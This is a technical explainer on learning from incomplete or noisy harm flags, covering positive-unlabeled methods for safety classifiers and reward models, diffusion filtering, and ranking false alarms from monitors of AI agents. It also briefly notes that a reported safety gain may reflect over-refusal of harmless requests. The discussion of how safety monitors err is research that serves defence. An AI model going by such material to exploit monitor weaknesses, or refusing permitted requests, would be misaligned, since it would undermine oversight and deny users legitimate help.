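If 1% of answers are harmful but the assumed rate is 0.5%, the effective rate is zero. Missed harmful answers then carry no weight, so the best classifier calls every answer harmless. If the assumed rate is 5%, the effective rate is 8.3%, and a missed harmful answer counts as much as nine false alarms. Du Plessis and colleagues conclude that learning from a rare labelled class requires an accurate estimate of its share.

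That formula treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. Repeating the algebra with a cost ratio of $C$ gives an effective cost ratio of $\big((C+1)\hat h-h\big)/h$.

| Assumed harm rate (true rate 1%) | Effective ratio if the developer wants 1 | Effective ratio if the developer wants 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 24.5 |
| 1% | 1 | 50 |
| 5% | 9 | 254 |

With a cost ratio of 50, an underestimate no longer makes the classifier ignore harm, but the effective cost ratio is still wrong by roughly the same factor as the estimate.

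A developer could instead make approved answers the labelled class, in which case 99% of the log would be positive. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a wrong guess at the harm rate then has little effect. Assuming 0.5% or 5% gives effective rates of 0.99% and 1.09%. But this advantage disappears when a missed harm counts 50 times as much as a wrongful refusal, because the loss from missed harm is now the difference between two large averages, and any error in that difference is multiplied by 50. If the developer assumes 5%, wrongful refusals get a negative weight, so the system that scores best refuses everything. The approach also assumes that users are equally likely to approve any good answer and never approve a harmful one, which isn't true of ratings of chat assistants.

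The most direct remedy is to have careful reviewers read a random sample of unflagged answers. In the running example, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 14 harmful answers, and usually between 7 and 21. Adding the flagged answers gives an estimated harm rate between 0.65% and 1.35%. The reviewers would have to find every harmful answer in the sample, whereas ordinary review catches 30%.

### Keeping unwanted images out of a generator

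Positive-unlabeled learning was designed for classifiers, but the same correction can be applied to models that generate content. *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) applies it to diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. During training, the model learns to predict the noise added to real images. Its error $\ell$ is small for the kinds of images it has learned to generate.

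Maximising the error $\ell$ on unwanted images has no natural stopping point, for the same reason that lowering the probability of a rejected answer has none. Takahashi and colleagues therefore treat $e^{-\ell}$ as the probability that an image is acceptable. The loss for a sensitive image becomes $-\log(1-e^{-\ell})$, which approaches zero as the error grows. They use this loss in the corrected risk and keep the rule that stops the risk from falling below zero.

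The experiments used stand-ins for sensitive images. For a model meant to draw even digits, the sensitive images were odd digits. The unlabelled training set contained 25,000 even and 2,500 odd digits, and another 2,500 odd digits were labelled as sensitive. The other image collections had the same proportions, with as few as 200 labelled images. One comparison model was trained on the unlabelled images alone. Another was also trained to make the labelled images less likely, but it treated all unlabelled images as acceptable. A separate classifier counted the sensitive images that each model generated.

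| Images the model should generate | Unlabelled images alone | Labelled images pushed down | Positive-unlabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even digits | 9.6% | 9.2% | 2.2% |
| Vehicles, not animals (CIFAR-10) | 23.8% | 24.0% | 15.8% |
| Vehicles, not animals (STL-10) | 17.6% | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| Men's faces, not women's (fine-tuned) | 13.4% | 13.2% | 2.7% |

Lowering the likelihood of the labelled sensitive images had almost no effect on its own. The unlabelled set still contained just as many sensitive images, and training kept making those more likely. The same could happen to a developer who trains on 300 rejected answers while treating 700 similar ones as accepted.

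Image quality sometimes fell as a result. Takahashi and colleagues measured it by a distance between generated and real images, which rose from 3.5 to 5.0 for even digits and from 30.5 to 39.1 for women's faces, although they call the deterioration extremely small. For vehicles in a fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model, the distance improved from 26.7 to 19.0.

The conditions were also easier than those in a chat log. Sensitive images made up 9% of the unlabelled data, half of all sensitive images had labels, and the researchers assumed a share of 10%, close to the true one. In another test, on CIFAR-10 vehicles, an assumed share of 15% to 20% worked best, so the most useful setting may not be the true share. The formula would also need changing for text, because a language model gives any particular long answer a tiny probability, and $e^{-\ell}$ would mark nearly all long answers as sensitive.

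### Preference training on incomplete reports

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a model that writes text. Radiologists often leave a visible finding out of a report because it has little to do with the reason for the X-ray. So a mentioned finding is a labelled positive, while an unmentioned one may be present or absent. The team had two radiologists re-examine X-rays from a public collection and counted a finding as present if either saw it. The original reports omitted 11% of cases of fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), 38% of partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) and 44% of enlarged heart (cardiomegaly).

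To build training pairs, the model writes a report and a separate language model edits it into two versions, one that mentions a given finding and one that doesn't. Ordinary DPO prefers whichever version agrees with the original report, so each omission teaches the model to omit. PU-DPO uses the corrected risk instead. If $\alpha$ is the true share of X-rays with the finding, the loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mentioned}}[\ell_{\text{mention}}]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_{\text{omit}}]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mentioned}}[\ell_{\text{omit}}],$$

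where $\ell_{\text{mention}}$ and $\ell_{\text{omit}}$ are the DPO losses for preferring each version. As in Kiryo and colleagues' method, the last two terms together can't count as less than zero.

In a controlled test, half the X-rays showed the finding, and the researchers deleted a random share of its mentions. The table shows the percentage of true findings that each model reported on 5,000 new images.

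| Mentions deleted | Effusion, DPO | Effusion, PU-DPO | Enlarged heart, DPO | Enlarged heart, PU-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75 | 76 | 77 | 80 |
| 10% | 73 | 77 | 79 | 79 |
| 20% | 69 | 76 | 75 | 81 |
| 30% | 73 | 76 | 68 | 78 |

PU-DPO maintained its detection rate as more mentions were deleted, while DPO's rate generally fell, though not steadily. For enlarged hearts, part of PU-DPO's advantage came from reporting the finding more often. With 30% of mentions deleted, PU-DPO correctly left it out for 87% of healthy patients, compared with 91% for DPO. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

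The researchers also tried wrong values of α on effusion with 20% of mentions deleted. Assuming 40% instead of the true 50% reduced detection to 69%, no better than DPO. Assuming 60% raised it to 81%, with slightly more false reports. On this evidence they recommend erring on the high side, but on real reports they call a low estimate safer. Both recommendations can be sensible, because α shifts the balance between misses and false alarms, and whether to guess high or low depends on which error is worse.

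On real reports, best-bin estimation gave α values between 9% and 17% for the subtypes in one collection. On 500 X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, PU-DPO recovered more omitted findings overall than DPO did, but Kobayashi and colleagues say the sample is too small to show that the improvement is consistent. The correction didn't help with enlarged hearts. Statistical tests suggested that mentioned and omitted cases of that condition look different, which breaks the assumption of uniform labelling.

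The loss could be adapted to chat safety. The two versions would be a refusal and an answer to the same prompt, and a flag would replace the mention. Training would prefer refusals on flagged prompts and answers on the whole log, minus the part of the preference for answers that comes from harm that nobody flagged. Kobayashi and colleagues didn't test this use, and a harm rate of 1% would be well below any share they tried.

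### Starting from a few reliable labels

Positive-unlabeled learning assumes that one collection is pure. Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025), in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, used a more general method that needs only two collections with different proportions of positives. Suppose one pile of answers is 60% harmful and another is 10% harmful. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the average losses on the two piles with every answer labelled harmless, the loss on truly harmless answers is

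$$1.2\,L_B-0.2\,L_A,$$

because the contributions of the harmful answers cancel. A similar combination gives the loss on harmful answers. The same approach could handle a flagged pile that includes some wrong flags, as long as the developer knows roughly how many.

A language model first sorts unlabelled texts into two piles. The researchers use 50 human-labelled examples to estimate the share of positives in each pile. They then train a classifier with the corrected loss, use it to sort the texts again, and repeat the process five times. The loss contains negative terms and can fall below zero, so they turn negative values into small penalties.

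One of the six tasks was to classify answers from a safety dataset as safe ("positive") or unsafe, using 164,236 question-answer pairs. With either 50 or 100 labels, accuracy rose over the rounds and ended close to that of a version given the exact shares. Ordinary training on the language model's labels failed on this task. But the method has little to learn from when the two piles have nearly the same composition, and Asano and colleagues saw only limited gains on another task where the initial labels were about 60% accurate.

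Fifty labels could be enough because about half the texts in each task were positive. If 1% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no harmful answers, and a sample of 100 has a 37% chance. A developer would need to use many of the labels on flagged answers, and would still need a large sample of unflagged answers to estimate the small share that are harmful.

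Semi-supervised learning uses labelled examples of both classes together with unlabelled data. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, trained a small language model to recognise harmful prompts and answers. They used 200 or 2,000 labelled examples, half of them harmful, and removed the labels from the rest of the dataset. In the methods they tested, the classifier labels an unlabelled text when it is confident enough, then learns to give a reworded copy the same label. For some versions, another model reworded the texts by replacing potentially harmful phrases with others of similar meaning.

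The F1 scores below combine the share of harmful texts found with the share of alarms that are correct. Each score comes from the semi-supervised method that did best in that case.

| Labelled examples | Prompts, labels only | Prompts, with unlabelled text | Answers, labels only | Answers, with unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.586 | 0.611 |
| 2,000 | 0.828 | 0.856 | 0.689 | 0.709 |
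| All (77,013 prompts, 34,038 answers) | 0.870 | | 0.721 | |

With 2,000 labels, the classifier came close to one trained on the full dataset. But semi-supervised training didn't always help on other data. On a set of prompts from OpenAI, every semi-supervised method with 2,000 labels scored below the classifier trained on the labels alone, which reached 0.659. Choosing the best of several methods after seeing the test results also makes the gains in the table look somewhat larger than they are.

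A chat developer can easily obtain known harmless examples, since 99 out of 100 random answers will pass a careful review. That makes the problem easier than pure positive-unlabeled learning, which has no labeled harmless examples. Labeled harmful answers are scarce, and they made up 1,000 of the 2,000 labels in the larger experiment.

### How far to trust the published gains

Many papers report that a new positive-unlabeled method beats earlier ones. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 such methods under the same conditions on two image collections and two smaller datasets. No method was best in every case, and some of the early, simple methods did well.

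When researchers compare methods that learn from positive and unlabelled data, they often choose settings and stopping times with a validation set that includes labelled negatives, although the methods are meant for cases where none exist. This can hide a complete failure. On one task built from CIFAR-10, a method called Holistic-PU reached 82% accuracy when its settings were chosen with true labels, but only 50%, no better than guessing, when they were chosen with just positive and unlabelled data.

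The other fault is that the corrected risk needs an average over all answers, but the labelled positives have usually been removed from the unlabelled data. In the running example, 0.70% of the unflagged answers are harmful, but the formula subtracts harm as if the share were 1%. Putting the flagged answers back in when computing the average corrects this. The table shows accuracy on two CIFAR-10 tasks, with settings chosen without true labels.

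| Method | Task 1 | Task 1, positives put back | Task 2 | Task 2, positives put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased risk | 80.2% | 85.9% | 66.2% | 77.2% |
| Non-negative risk | 82.0% | 85.5% | 74.3% | 77.7% |
| Dist-PU, a later method | 81.6% | 87.1% | 73.5% | 72.6% |

Putting the positives back improved the unbiased risk by 6 and 11 points, more than most newer methods gain over older ones. It also removed most of the apparent advantage of the non-negative correction. The correction may still be useful, because Wang and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on validation data, which may have stopped the uncorrected model before it memorised much. Dist-PU was the most accurate method on the first task but fell behind both older methods on the second.

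A developer can choose settings without known negatives by estimating accuracy from the positives that a classifier finds and the share of the log that it calls negative. The same approach works when a missed harmful answer counts more than a wrong refusal. Suppose a system would refuse 2,000 of the 100,000 requests in the running example and catches 80% of held-out flagged answers. If every harmful answer is equally likely to be flagged and the harm rate is 1%, the system catches about 800 harmful answers and misses 200, so about 1,200 of its refusals are wrong. With a cost ratio of 50, meaning that one missed harmful answer counts as much as 50 wrong refusals, the total cost is 50 × 200 + 1,200, or 11,200, compared with 50,000 for a system that never refuses. A developer can compare finished models this way without any confirmed harmless answers, but an error in the assumed harm rate changes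 the comparison.

The benchmark is less informative about rare harm. In both image collections, a classifier that labeled every image positive was right half the time, so positives and negatives were about equally common in the test data. At a harm rate of 1%, the estimates depend much more on the assumed rate, and the ranking of the methods could be quite different.

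## When some harms are flagged more readily than others

Reviewers are more likely to notice crude instructions for a poisoning than a fluent, friendly answer with one wrong dose. The corrections in the previous section assume that reviewers catch 30% of harmful answers whatever the content, which would make the flagged answers a representative sample. If reviewers mostly catch blatant harms, the model learns mostly about those. Such uneven labelling is common. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, gives the example of illness, where income and the severity of symptoms affect whether a patient sees a doctor and gets a diagnosis.

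### A flagging probability for each kind of answer

Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, replaced the constant flagging probability with a function of the answer's attributes $x$:

$$e(x)=P(\text{flag}\mid\text{harm},x).$$

In this setting, called "selected at random", flagging may depend on anything in $x$, such as the answer's subject or tone. Among harmful answers with the same attributes, which ones reviewers flag is random.

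Suppose reviewers flag 60% of blatant harms and 5% of subtle ones, and still never flag a harmless answer. The running example's 1,000 harmful answers and 300 flags then split as follows.

| | Harmful answers | Flagged | Missed | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 455 | 273 | 182 | 91% |
| Subtle | 545 | 27 | 518 | 9% |

Subtle harms make up more than half of all harm but only about a tenth of the flags. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves the general rule that a kind of harm's share of the flags equals its share of all harm times $e(x)/c$, where $e(x)$ is its flagging probability and $c$ is the average flagging probability. Here the factor is 0.6/0.3, or 2, for blatant harms and 0.05/0.3, or one sixth, for subtle ones.

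Ignoring this difference changes the effective cost ratio without the developer noticing. Suppose the developer sets a cost ratio of 50 and assumes that every harmful answer has a 0.3 probability of being flagged. The system then refuses when the probability of a flag exceeds 1/170. For subtle harms, that cutoff corresponds to an 11.8% probability of harm, as if the cost ratio were 7.5. For blatant harms, it corresponds to 1%, as if the ratio were 101. The correct cutoffs are flag probabilities of 1/1,020 for subtle harms and 1/85 for blatant ones.

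### Weighting each flag by the harm it represents

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) extends the corrected loss to uneven flagging. Each flagged answer represents $1/e$ harmful answers instead of 3.33, where $e$ is its own probability of being flagged. It is given weight $1/e$ with the label "harmful" and weight $1-1/e$, which is negative, with the label "harmless". Unflagged answers are still labelled "harmless" with a weight of 1.

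To see why this works, take a harmful answer with a loss of $\ell_1$ under the label "harmful" and $\ell_0$ under the label "harmless". Reviewers flag it with probability $e$, so on average it contributes

$$e\Big[\tfrac1e\,\ell_1+\big(1-\tfrac1e\big)\ell_0\Big]+(1-e)\,\ell_0=\ell_1,$$

which is what it would contribute with perfect labels.

In the example, a blatant flagged answer gets weights of 1.67 and −0.67, and a subtle one gets 20 and −19. The 27 subtle flags then count as 540 harmful answers, close to the true 545. With a cost ratio of 50, the weight on the "harmful" label becomes 83 for a blatant flag and 1,000 for a subtle one, whereas under the constant assumption every flag gets 167.

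Such large weights make the estimate noisy. Reviewers could easily have flagged 22 or 32 subtle answers instead of 27, which would have made the estimated number of subtle harms 440 or 640. Bekker and colleagues bound this kind of sampling error using the largest unweighted loss. When $e$ is 5%, the weighted loss on one flagged answer can be 20 times as large, so their bound is too low here.

Errors in the assumed flagging probability also change how much a harm counts in the loss. If the developer assumes $\hat e$ when the true probability is $e$, each harmful answer counts as $e/\hat e$ harmful answers on average. For subtle harms with a true probability of 5%, assuming 30% makes each answer count as a sixth of an answer, while assuming 0.5% makes it count as ten. An underestimate can inflate a harm's weight without limit, while an overestimate can at worst reduce it to zero.

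*PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by rescaling the weights to sum to one and then multiplying by a separately obtained harm rate. If every estimate of $e$ is too low by the same factor, the error cancels. On unevenly labelled handwritten digits, this raised the non-negative estimator's accuracy from 87.8% to 92.5%. The gains were much smaller on photographs (82.5% to 83.3%) and on data from an Alzheimer's study (69.2% to 69.4%).

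### What the log cannot show

The same flags can fit different harm rates, as they can when the flagging probability is constant, but this ambiguity now affects each kind of answer separately. Suppose reviewers flag 1% of answers of some kind. It could be that 1.7% of these answers are harmful and reviewers catch 60% of the harmful ones, or that 20% are harmful and reviewers catch 5%. With a cost ratio of 50, the system should answer such requests in the first case and refuse them in the second, but both cases fit the log equally well.

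Bekker and Davis point out that the data can be fit perfectly by an extreme model in which reviewers catch every harmful answer and the probability of harm equals the probability of a flag. Under this model, no unflagged answer is harmful.

They solve this by assuming that flagging depends on fewer attributes than harm does. If reviewers choose what to read by subject alone, the flagging probability is constant within each subject, and the developer can apply the methods of the previous section to one subject at a time. Each subject must then contain some kind of answer that is certain to be harmful, and subtle harms may not meet this condition. If even the clearest subtle cases are harmful only 80% of the time, reviewers flag at most 4% of any kind. The developer would then take the flagging probability to be 4% instead of 5% and overestimate subtle harm by a quarter.

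Splitting the data by subject also leaves little to learn from in each part, so Bekker and colleagues estimate harm and flagging together. Their algorithm starts with rough estimates of the probability of harm $p$ and the flagging probability $e$. It computes the probability that each unflagged answer is harmful,

$$\frac{p(1-e)}{1-pe},$$

then retrains both models with these probabilities as weights, and repeats. If an answer looked 50% likely to be harmful, the absence of a flag lowers this to 29% when reviewers catch 60% of such harms, but only to 49% when they catch 5%.

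On eight datasets with artificially uneven labels, this algorithm did significantly better than methods that assume a constant labelling probability. Treating all unlabelled examples as negative also sometimes beat those methods. But the researchers specified for the algorithm which attributes governed the labelling, the labelling probabilities ranged only from 20% to 80%, and the rarest positive class made up 11% of its dataset.

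A model can fail without that knowledge, as a medical simulation in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) shows. Half of the 4,000 simulated patients would eventually develop a condition, and for half of those, the study ended before the diagnosis. Two attributes determined who developed the condition and two others determined when doctors diagnosed it. A model that used only the relevant attributes to predict labelling did nearly as well as one trained on the true outcomes. A model that used all four attributes for both predictions "completely fails", in the paper's words. The fit depends only on the product of the two probabilities, so the two halves of such a model can even swap roles. A safety classifier that uses the whole answer to estimate both harm and flagging has the same problem.

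The developer can instead measure the flagging probability by mixing known harmful answers into the reviewers' queue. If 400 of these are subtle, reviewers would flag about 20, usually between 16 and 24. This would put the weight on a subtle flag between 17 and 25. The test covers only the subtle harms the developer already knows about.

### When the harms themselves change

If reviewers never flag some kind of harm, weighting can't correct for the gap, because there are no flagged answers to weight. This happens whenever a new harm appears after the developer has collected the flags. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) showed that a classifier can still learn to recognise new harms, as long as the harmless answers stay the same.

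Their approach needs the flagged answers from an old log, the rest of that log, a new log without any flags, and the harm rate in each log. The developer first trains a positive-unlabeled classifier on the old log and weights each old answer by its probability of being harmless. The weighted answers stand in for a collection of harmless ones. Anything that the new log contains beyond its share of harmless answers must then be harmful. If the new harm rate is $h'$,

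$$h'\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new harm}}[\ell_1]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{new log}}[\ell_1]-(1-h')\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[\ell_1].$$

Hammoudeh and Lowd also combined both steps in a single formula, but it is harder to optimise and was usually less accurate.

In one test, the labelled positives were pictures of cats and dogs, the positives that the classifier had to find were planes and cars, and the negatives were deer and horses. The new methods misclassified 11% to 15% of the images, compared with 47.5% for the non-negative estimator and 33% for a method that reweights the old data to resemble the new. In another test, the methods learned from spam collected in 2005 and had to recognise spam from 2007. The new methods had error rates of 25% to 33%, compared with 35% to 41% for the two older methods. The legitimate emails had changed too, so the new methods tolerated some violation of their main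 assumption. But a classifier trained on labelled 2007 emails misclassified only 0.6%. When nothing had shifted, the ordinary non-negative estimator was more accurate, misclassifying 5.5% of handwritten digits, compared with 10% to 12% for the new methods.

Positives made up at least 40% of the test data in these experiments. At a harm rate of 1%, the formula subtracts 99% of one average from another, and a small change in harmless traffic could affect the result more than all the harm does. If a new product feature brought in a kind of harmless request that made up 2% of the new log, the method could count the answers to those requests as harm because the old harmless answers included none like them.

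### Learning from approvals and silence

A developer may have no flags at all, only signs of approval. ImplicitRM, Wang and colleagues' method for implicit feedback, trains a reward model on signals such as a user copying an answer. The only labelled examples are now good answers. The method assumes that a user copies an answer exactly when the answer is good and the user is ready to give feedback. Each case falls into one of four groups, depending on which of these conditions hold, and the three groups without a copy look the same in the log.

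| Answer | User ready to give feedback | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | Copied |
| Good | No | Silence |
| Bad | Yes | Silence |
| Bad | No | Silence |

Readiness varies with the kind of conversation. Users often copy a satisfactory answer to a factual question, but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they like it. ImplicitRM therefore estimates two probabilities for each answer, $p$ that it is good and $t$ that the user is ready to give feedback. The probability that an answer is good although the user stayed silent is

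$$w=\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}.$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and $t$ is 0.5, silence lowers the probability that the answer is good from 0.8 to 0.67. If $t$ is 0.05, as it might be in casual conversation, silence lowers that probability only to 0.79.

The loss on a silent answer is

$$-\,w\log p-(1-w)\log(1-p),$$

so each silent answer counts partly as good and partly as bad. For a copied answer, $w$ is 1. These are the weights from Bekker and colleagues' algorithm, with good answers in place of harmful ones. A similar loss trains the estimate of readiness. Both estimates come from small networks on top of a frozen language model, and training recomputes the weights at every step but treats them as constants within it.

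The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known true ratings, hiding some of the ratings to simulate silence. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence treated as rejection | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Non-negative estimator | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| LaGAM, another positive-unlabeled method | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
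| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset about harm, LaGAM was the strongest competitor, and ImplicitRM beat it by much less than it beat the non-negative estimator. ImplicitRM's advantage over treating silence as rejection was largest when approvals were rare. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when users approved 10% of good answers and 0.10 when they approved 90%.

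The team then used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train chat models with GRPO for 20 steps. Another language model judged whether the answers to harmful prompts were safe. These are the shares of safe answers for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence treated as rejection | 83.8% | 90.1% | 76.5% |
| LaGAM | 90.6% | 94.1% | 83.7% |
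| ImplicitRM | 92.6% | 97.1% | 88.3% |

A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also scored highest with ImplicitRM, at 98.2%, 98.7% and 89.7%. The judge's instructions count refusals as safe, and the paper reports no test of over-refusal, so some of the gain may come from refusing more often, including when requests are harmless.

### Does ImplicitRM separate approval from readiness?

The probability that a user copies an answer is $pt$, where $p$ is approval and $t$ is readiness, so the data constrain only this product, just as flags constrain only the product of harm and flagging probability. ImplicitRM's two networks have the same structure and take the same input, so the likelihood doesn't determine which one learns approval and which learns readiness. One perfect fit sets $p$ to 1 for every answer and assumes that whenever a user didn't copy an answer, the user wasn't ready. For a safety developer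 this is the worst solution, because the reward model would approve of every harmful answer.

Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. But computing those probabilities requires knowing $p$, which the model is being trained to estimate. Bekker and colleagues had already warned that a loss of this form is biased when the weights come from the model's own predictions, noting that a model that always predicts the labelled class has an expected loss of zero. The same is true of ImplicitRM, ignoring a small smoothing constant, because $w$ is 1 when $p$ is 1, which makes the loss zero.

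The experiments don't test whether the method can handle uneven readiness. In the simulation, every good answer had the same chance of being approved. Ordinary positive-unlabeled methods assume this constant labelling probability, so ImplicitRM's advantage over them must have another cause. Part of its advantage over treating silence as rejection may also come from the scale of the scores. A model that treats silence as rejection would still rank the answers correctly, but its scores would be too low, which R² penalises.

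Two ablations were meant to show which part of the method matters, but the paper labels them inconsistently. The text describes the first, which scored 0.68 on PKU-SafeRLHF, as ignoring the possibility that a silent answer is good, and the second, which scored 0.65, as no longer learning readiness. The results table reverses the labels, listing the first as the version that ignores uneven readiness. The text's description of the first version also can't be complete, because ignoring good answers among the silent ones gives the same loss as treating silence as rejection, which scored only 0.55. Wang and colleagues also take the drop in the version with fixed readiness as evidence that readiness varied between answers, but their simulation gave every good answer the same chance of approval. The fixed estimate could have done badly simply because its overall level was wrong.

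Real feedback would also break the assumption that users approve only of good answers, as the ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations suggest.

### Finding a safety monitor's false alarms

An automatic monitor can select examples even more unevenly than people do. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that check AI agents' use of tools such as web browsers. In four pairings of a benchmark with a monitor, 39% to 58% of the alarms concerned safe behaviour. The researchers wanted to put these false alarms first in the queue for human review, without any labelled alarms to learn from.

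The researchers had 40 verified safe records of agent behaviour for each pairing, all of which the monitor had passed. Safe behaviour is the labelled class here, but the researchers were looking for safe records that the monitor had rejected. These false alarms had no chance of being labelled, so inverse-probability weighting would have to divide by zero. A classifier trained in the ordinary way may learn to reproduce the monitor's decisions, including its mistakes.

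Their method first trains a classifier to tell the known safe records from the alarms, which shows where the monitor's decision boundary lies. It shifts the internal representations of the safe records towards that boundary, so that they look more like false alarms, and gives less weight to shifts that seem doubtful. It then trains a model to rank safe records above alarms, pushing alarms down less strongly if they look plausibly safe. Because models trained from different random starting points ranked the alarms differently, the method takes the median rank from three of them and trains a final model to reproduce that order. Finally, it adjusts the order using similarities among the alarms and between alarms and groups of safe records.

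The test set contained 510 alarms, 239 of them false. With a budget of 5%, reviewers could read 27 alarms.

| How the alarms were ordered | False alarms among the 27 |
|---|---|
| The monitor's own scores | 12.0 |
| Bekker and Davis's algorithm | 12.0 |
| PULDA, the best of eight other positive-unlabeled methods | 17.0 |
| A language model that judged each alarm afresh | 18.0 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 22.7 |

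The fractions come from averaging three training runs. A random order would find between 12 and 13, so neither the monitor's scores nor Bekker and Davis's algorithm helped. The algorithm can correct for uneven labelling only if every kind of positive example has some chance of being labelled.

More verified examples improved the ranking. Average precision, which is higher when false alarms come earlier in the queue, rose from 59% with 10 safe records per pairing to 66% with 80.

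On a larger set of 4,054 alarms from another benchmark, the method found 94 false alarms within the 5% budget, compared with 66 for PULDA and 34 for the monitor's own order. Only 16% of the full set were false, far fewer than in the main test, so the share of false alarms depends heavily on the data. The budget covered about 200 alarms, so more than half of those ranked most likely to be false were real. Yan and colleagues therefore use the ranking only to decide which alarms people review first, and leave every alarm in force until someone has reviewed it.

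## When rejections are mislabelled

The reviewers in the running example wrongly flag only one harmless answer in 990, a false-flag rate of 0.1%. If half of all answers were harmful, this would hardly matter, because the log would contain 15,000 correct flags and 50 wrong ones. At a harm rate of 1%, it contains 300 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. If the false-flag rate rose to 1%, there would be 990 wrong flags, and more than three quarters of the rejected answers would be harmless. Missed harmful answers have a much smaller effect on the unflagged group, where they make up only 0.7% of answers.

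A higher weight on rejections amplifies the effect of wrong flags as well as right ones. How much damage this does depends on where the wrong flags fall. If reviewers wrongly flag 0.1% of every kind of harmless answer, a classifier refuses a completely harmless kind of request only at a weight above 999. But mistakes tend to cluster. If reviewers wrongly flag 3% of the answers to nurses' questions about doses, a weight of 33 makes the classifier refuse all such questions.

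### A loss that allows for both errors

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived a loss that corrects for missed harms and wrong flags together. Let $\rho_m$ be the reviewers' miss rate and $\rho_f$ their false-flag rate. As before, $\ell_1$ is the loss on an answer under the label "harmful" and $\ell_0$ the loss under the label "harmless". The corrected losses are

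$$\frac{(1-\rho_f)\,\ell_1-\rho_m\,\ell_0}{1-\rho_m-\rho_f}\ \text{ for a flagged answer,}$$

$$\frac{(1-\rho_m)\,\ell_0-\rho_f\,\ell_1}{1-\rho_m-\rho_f}\ \text{ for an unflagged one.}$$

With a miss rate of 70% and a false-flag rate of 0.1%, the divisor is 0.299. A flagged answer then has a loss of $3.34\,\ell_1-2.34\,\ell_0$, and an unflagged answer has a loss of $1.003\,\ell_0-0.0033\,\ell_1$. Reviewers flag a harmful answer 30% of the time, so on average it contributes

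$$0.3\,(3.34\,\ell_1-2.34\,\ell_0)+0.7\,(1.003\,\ell_0-0.0033\,\ell_1)=\ell_1,$$

apart from rounding, which is what it would contribute with perfect labels. A harmless answer contributes $\ell_0$ in the same way.

The tiny negative weight on unflagged answers cancels the wrong flags. Over the whole log, the 400 flagged answers have a total weight of about 1,336 under the label "harmful", and the 99,600 unflagged answers subtract about 333. That leaves roughly 1,000, the true number of harmful answers.

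If reviewers never flag a harmless answer, $\rho_f$ is zero. A flagged answer then has weights of 3.33 and −2.33, and an unflagged answer has a weight of 1. This is the corrected loss of positive-unlabeled learning, which Natarajan and colleagues mention as one case of their setting. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) makes the same connection for examples with several labels, some of them missing.

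As in positive-unlabeled learning, a network can keep lowering this loss by memorising the flagged answers, and here it would memorise the 100 wrong flags along with the correct ones.

### How much a flag should count

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*, extended the method to errors with unequal costs. If the system should refuse when the probability of harm exceeds δ, it should refuse when the probability of a flag exceeds

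$$\rho_f+(1-\rho_m-\rho_f)\,\delta.$$

For a cost ratio of 50, δ is 1/51. With the example's error rates, the threshold is 0.69%, which corresponds to a weight of 145 on each flagged answer. The table shows how the weight changes with the false-flag rate when reviewers miss 70% of harmful answers.

| False-flag rate | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Right weight for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 300 | 169 |
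| 0.1% | about 100 | 300 | 145 |
| 1% | 990 | 300 | 63 |
| 5% | 4,950 | 300 | 17 |

Missed harms justify weighting flags more heavily than the cost ratio alone suggests, but wrong flags justify weighting them less. A developer who corrects only for missed harms can end up with a system that refuses every request. With a weight of 169, for example, the system refuses when the probability of a flag exceeds 0.59%. If the false-flag rate is 1%, even harmless requests exceed that threshold.

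Balancing the classes avoids this problem. Natarajan and colleagues show that, if success is measured by the average of the two classes' accuracies, the best threshold on the probability of harm is the harm rate, whatever the two error rates are. Balancing flagged and unflagged answers with a weight of 249 therefore puts the threshold at a 1% probability of harm, just as balancing the true classes would. The developer doesn't need to know how reliable the reviewers are, but has to accept a cost ratio of 99.

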